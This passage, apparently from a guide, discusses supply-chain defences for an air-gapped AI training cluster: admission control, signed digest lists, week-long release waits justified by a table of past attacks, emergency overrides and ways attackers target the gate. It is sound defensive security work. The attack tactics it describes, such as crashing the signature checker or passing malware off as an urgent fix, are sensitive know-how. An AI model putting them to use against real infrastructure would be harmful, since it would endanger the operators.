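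After a job starts, a program still compares it with the current policies at least once a day and alerts its owner if it no longer complies. An enclave needs repeated checks too, because a check at installation can't help if somebody discovers that quickhash is malicious a month after the gate admitted it.

Google's model is weakest for software like rowferry. The company acknowledges that it often lacks the review controls over outside developers' changes to open-source code that it has over changes to its own. It can confirm that it imported the version it chose, but this doesn't establish that the version is safe.

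Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers, has a similar checkpoint called admission control. It examines every request to start a container, whoever makes it. Attested Delivery stresses two settings. The first blocks the container when a check fails, instead of only writing a warning. The second blocks the container when the checking program doesn't respond, because an attacker could otherwise take that program offline and start any container. The guide recommends logging violations without blocking for a while first, to find legitimate software that the rule would stop.

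The identities a policy accepts matter as much as its settings. Petrov's example accepts a signature from any project on the company's code server, so anyone who can run a signing job there could probably sign an image that the gate would accept. Attested Delivery's example accepts only one workflow on one branch, which is much safer.

Admission control also has a gap that affects rowferry. It checks container images, so it misses any Python package that someone installs in a running container. The staff can close the gap by building rowferry into an approved image and making the running container's files read-only.

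Thiergart and colleagues go further for the Weight Enclaves, banning interactive coding environments so that an engineer can't type a program into a notebook beside the weights. The training chips must also verify a signature on all code before running it, including the small routines for individual calculations. The signature check wouldn't stop a malicious rowferry, because a data loader normally runs on the server's ordinary processor, but the wider rule that enclaves run only listed software would cover it.

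Much of the draft's acquisition and supply-chain material concerns hardware, such as testing a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, but two of its other ideas apply well to software. Where no outside supplier is safe enough, the organisation develops its own replacement and keeps the source, build scripts and tests needed to maintain it. It also records which version of its detection program screened each piece of data, so that it can screen the data again when detection improves. A gate could likewise record which set of rules it applied to each piece of software, and recheck everything it admitted under older rules.

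The gate could publish its list of approved digests inside the cluster as a TUF targets file that expires after two weeks. To withdraw quickhash, the staff sign a new list without it. Machines that check the list daily get the new version within a day, and a machine that an attacker has cut off from new lists stops installing anything once its copy expires.

### How long should a release wait?

A waiting period gives other people time to find a malicious release before the gate admits it. Seven well-known attacks show how long that can take. Each figure is the time from the first malicious release to a public warning, a private warning to distributors, or removal, whichever has the clearest date on record.

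| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Caught by a seven-day wait? |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 2026 | 30 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Axios, 2026 | 2 hours 54 minutes | Yes |
| torchtriton (PyTorch), 2022 | About 5 days | Yes |
| xz, 2024 | 33 days | No |
| Codecov, 2021 | About 2 months | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | More than 8 months | No |

A one-day wait would have stopped three of the seven, and a one-week wait would have stopped four. Stopping five would have required a wait of nearly five weeks. A week is therefore a sensible default, because longer waits add little for the delay they cause.

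The table makes waiting look more effective than it is, because it can include only attacks that somebody noticed. It also mixes two kinds of attacker. The thieves behind TanStack and LiteLLM wanted as many victims as possible, and conspicuous malware gets caught quickly. An intelligence service that wants one training cluster can write code that does nothing anywhere else, so waiting a week while other people use the software won't reveal it.

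Some developers object that waiting only works if someone else uses the software first. That is partly true, since Freund found the xz backdoor because he was running it. But StepSecurity's scanner flagged TanStack's packages by examining their contents soon after publication, and scanners like it would still work if every company waited a week.

The wait only helps if the fetcher checks again at the end, so on the seventh day it queries PyPI, the advisories and the log again. The clock should start at a time the publisher can't choose, such as the upload time that PyPI records. Each new version should have its own wait. Otherwise an attacker could publish a harmless 2.4.1, let it age, and use its record to get 2.4.2 admitted early.

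The main drawback of a delay at the gate is that it holds up urgent fixes. Suppose rowferry 2.4.0 has a flaw that lets a specially made data file run code. The air gap gives little protection, because training data from outside enters the cluster, so a week's delay leaves a known hole open. The fix for a flaw in rowferry's function for downloading files from the web could wait, since nothing in the cluster can reach the web.

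The staff can often avoid the choice for the dangerous flaw. If the fix changes 12 lines, an engineer can apply those lines to the 2.4.0 source that the gate already holds, and two approvers can read them the same day. The patched source won't match any published digest, so the gate has to treat it as in-house software and build it itself. If that isn't practical, the two approvers can shorten the wait, as long as every other check passes.

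Gate operators should be suspicious of urgent requests. In the xz attack, the Hans Jansen account asked Debian to update to the backdoored release. An attacker who knows that security fixes skip the queue will describe the malicious release as a security fix.

### Attacking the gate itself

An attacker who controls the gate doesn't need to fool its checks. The obvious target is the gate's signing key, which is hard to steal if it is kept in a hardware device on an offline machine. Machines inside also require two approvers' signatures, so a stolen gate key isn't enough to admit software. Staff can replace the key using the same overlapping method that TUF uses for its root files, so the cluster doesn't have to trust a new key just because one person vouches for it.

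An attacker gains more by taking over the checker than by stealing its key, because the checker produces the evidence that approvers read. Thiergart and colleagues require two network encryptors from different suppliers on each line between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's product can't expose the traffic. Running two verification programs from different developers on separate machines would give the gate similar protection. These programs also have to pass the gate. Sigstore tells users to verify its own program, Cosign, with a key obtained through TUF, but notes that version 3.0.1 lacks the signatures needed to do this.

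Exceptions give attackers an easier way in. A gate that requires provenance will accumulate exceptions for packages that lack it, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. Each exception should name a digest instead of a package, and expire after a few months. At Google, changing a service's policy requires a code change that another person must review, which stops one employee from loosening the rules alone.

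Google also lets developers override the check during an outage by setting a flag that allows unreviewed code to run. The developer has to give a reason, and the system records a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a company that needs to restore service to customers quickly, but it detects misuse only after the code has run.

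An enclave can have a stricter emergency route, because most emergencies there start with a bad update and are fixed by going back to the last working version. The route could therefore allow only software that the gate has already approved, under a fresh list signed by two people. An attacker may still try to cause an emergency, for instance by crashing the program that checks signatures, hoping that tired staff will turn enforcement off, so nobody on call should be able to turn it off alone.

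### Three past attacks and the safeguards that ranked highest

*Closing the Chain* (Hamer et al., 2025) examines which safeguards would have helped most in the SolarWinds, xz and Log4j incidents. Log4j is a Java logging library in which researchers disclosed a severe flaw in December 2021. The team collected the attackers' techniques from 106 reports and matched them to 73 security tasks from ten frameworks, using four methods, one of them based on a language model.

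The three highest-ranked tasks were role-based access control, system monitoring and boundary protection. Role-based access control gives each person and program only the permissions its job requires, and boundary protection controls traffic between networks. These tasks limit what software can do once it is running, or help people notice what it does, but they don't check where it came from.

An organisation that spends its whole budget on provenance would still be exposed to flaws in genuine software. The flawed Log4j releases were genuine and contained an honest mistake, so they would have passed every check at the gate. The SolarWinds backdoor had to contact the attackers' servers for instructions, which it could not have done from a network with no outside connection.

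The ranking fits a training cluster less well than an ordinary company because the cluster already has the strictest boundary available, and a data loader can corrupt training batches without connecting to anything outside. Three attacks are also a small sample, and the ranking places safeguards that counter many techniques above a single check that might have stopped an attack at the start.

Hamer and colleagues also found three useful tasks missing from all ten frameworks, so an organisation could follow all ten and still be exposed. One was helping to sustain the open-source projects the organisation depends on, as someone might have done for xz before Jia Tan volunteered to help maintain it.
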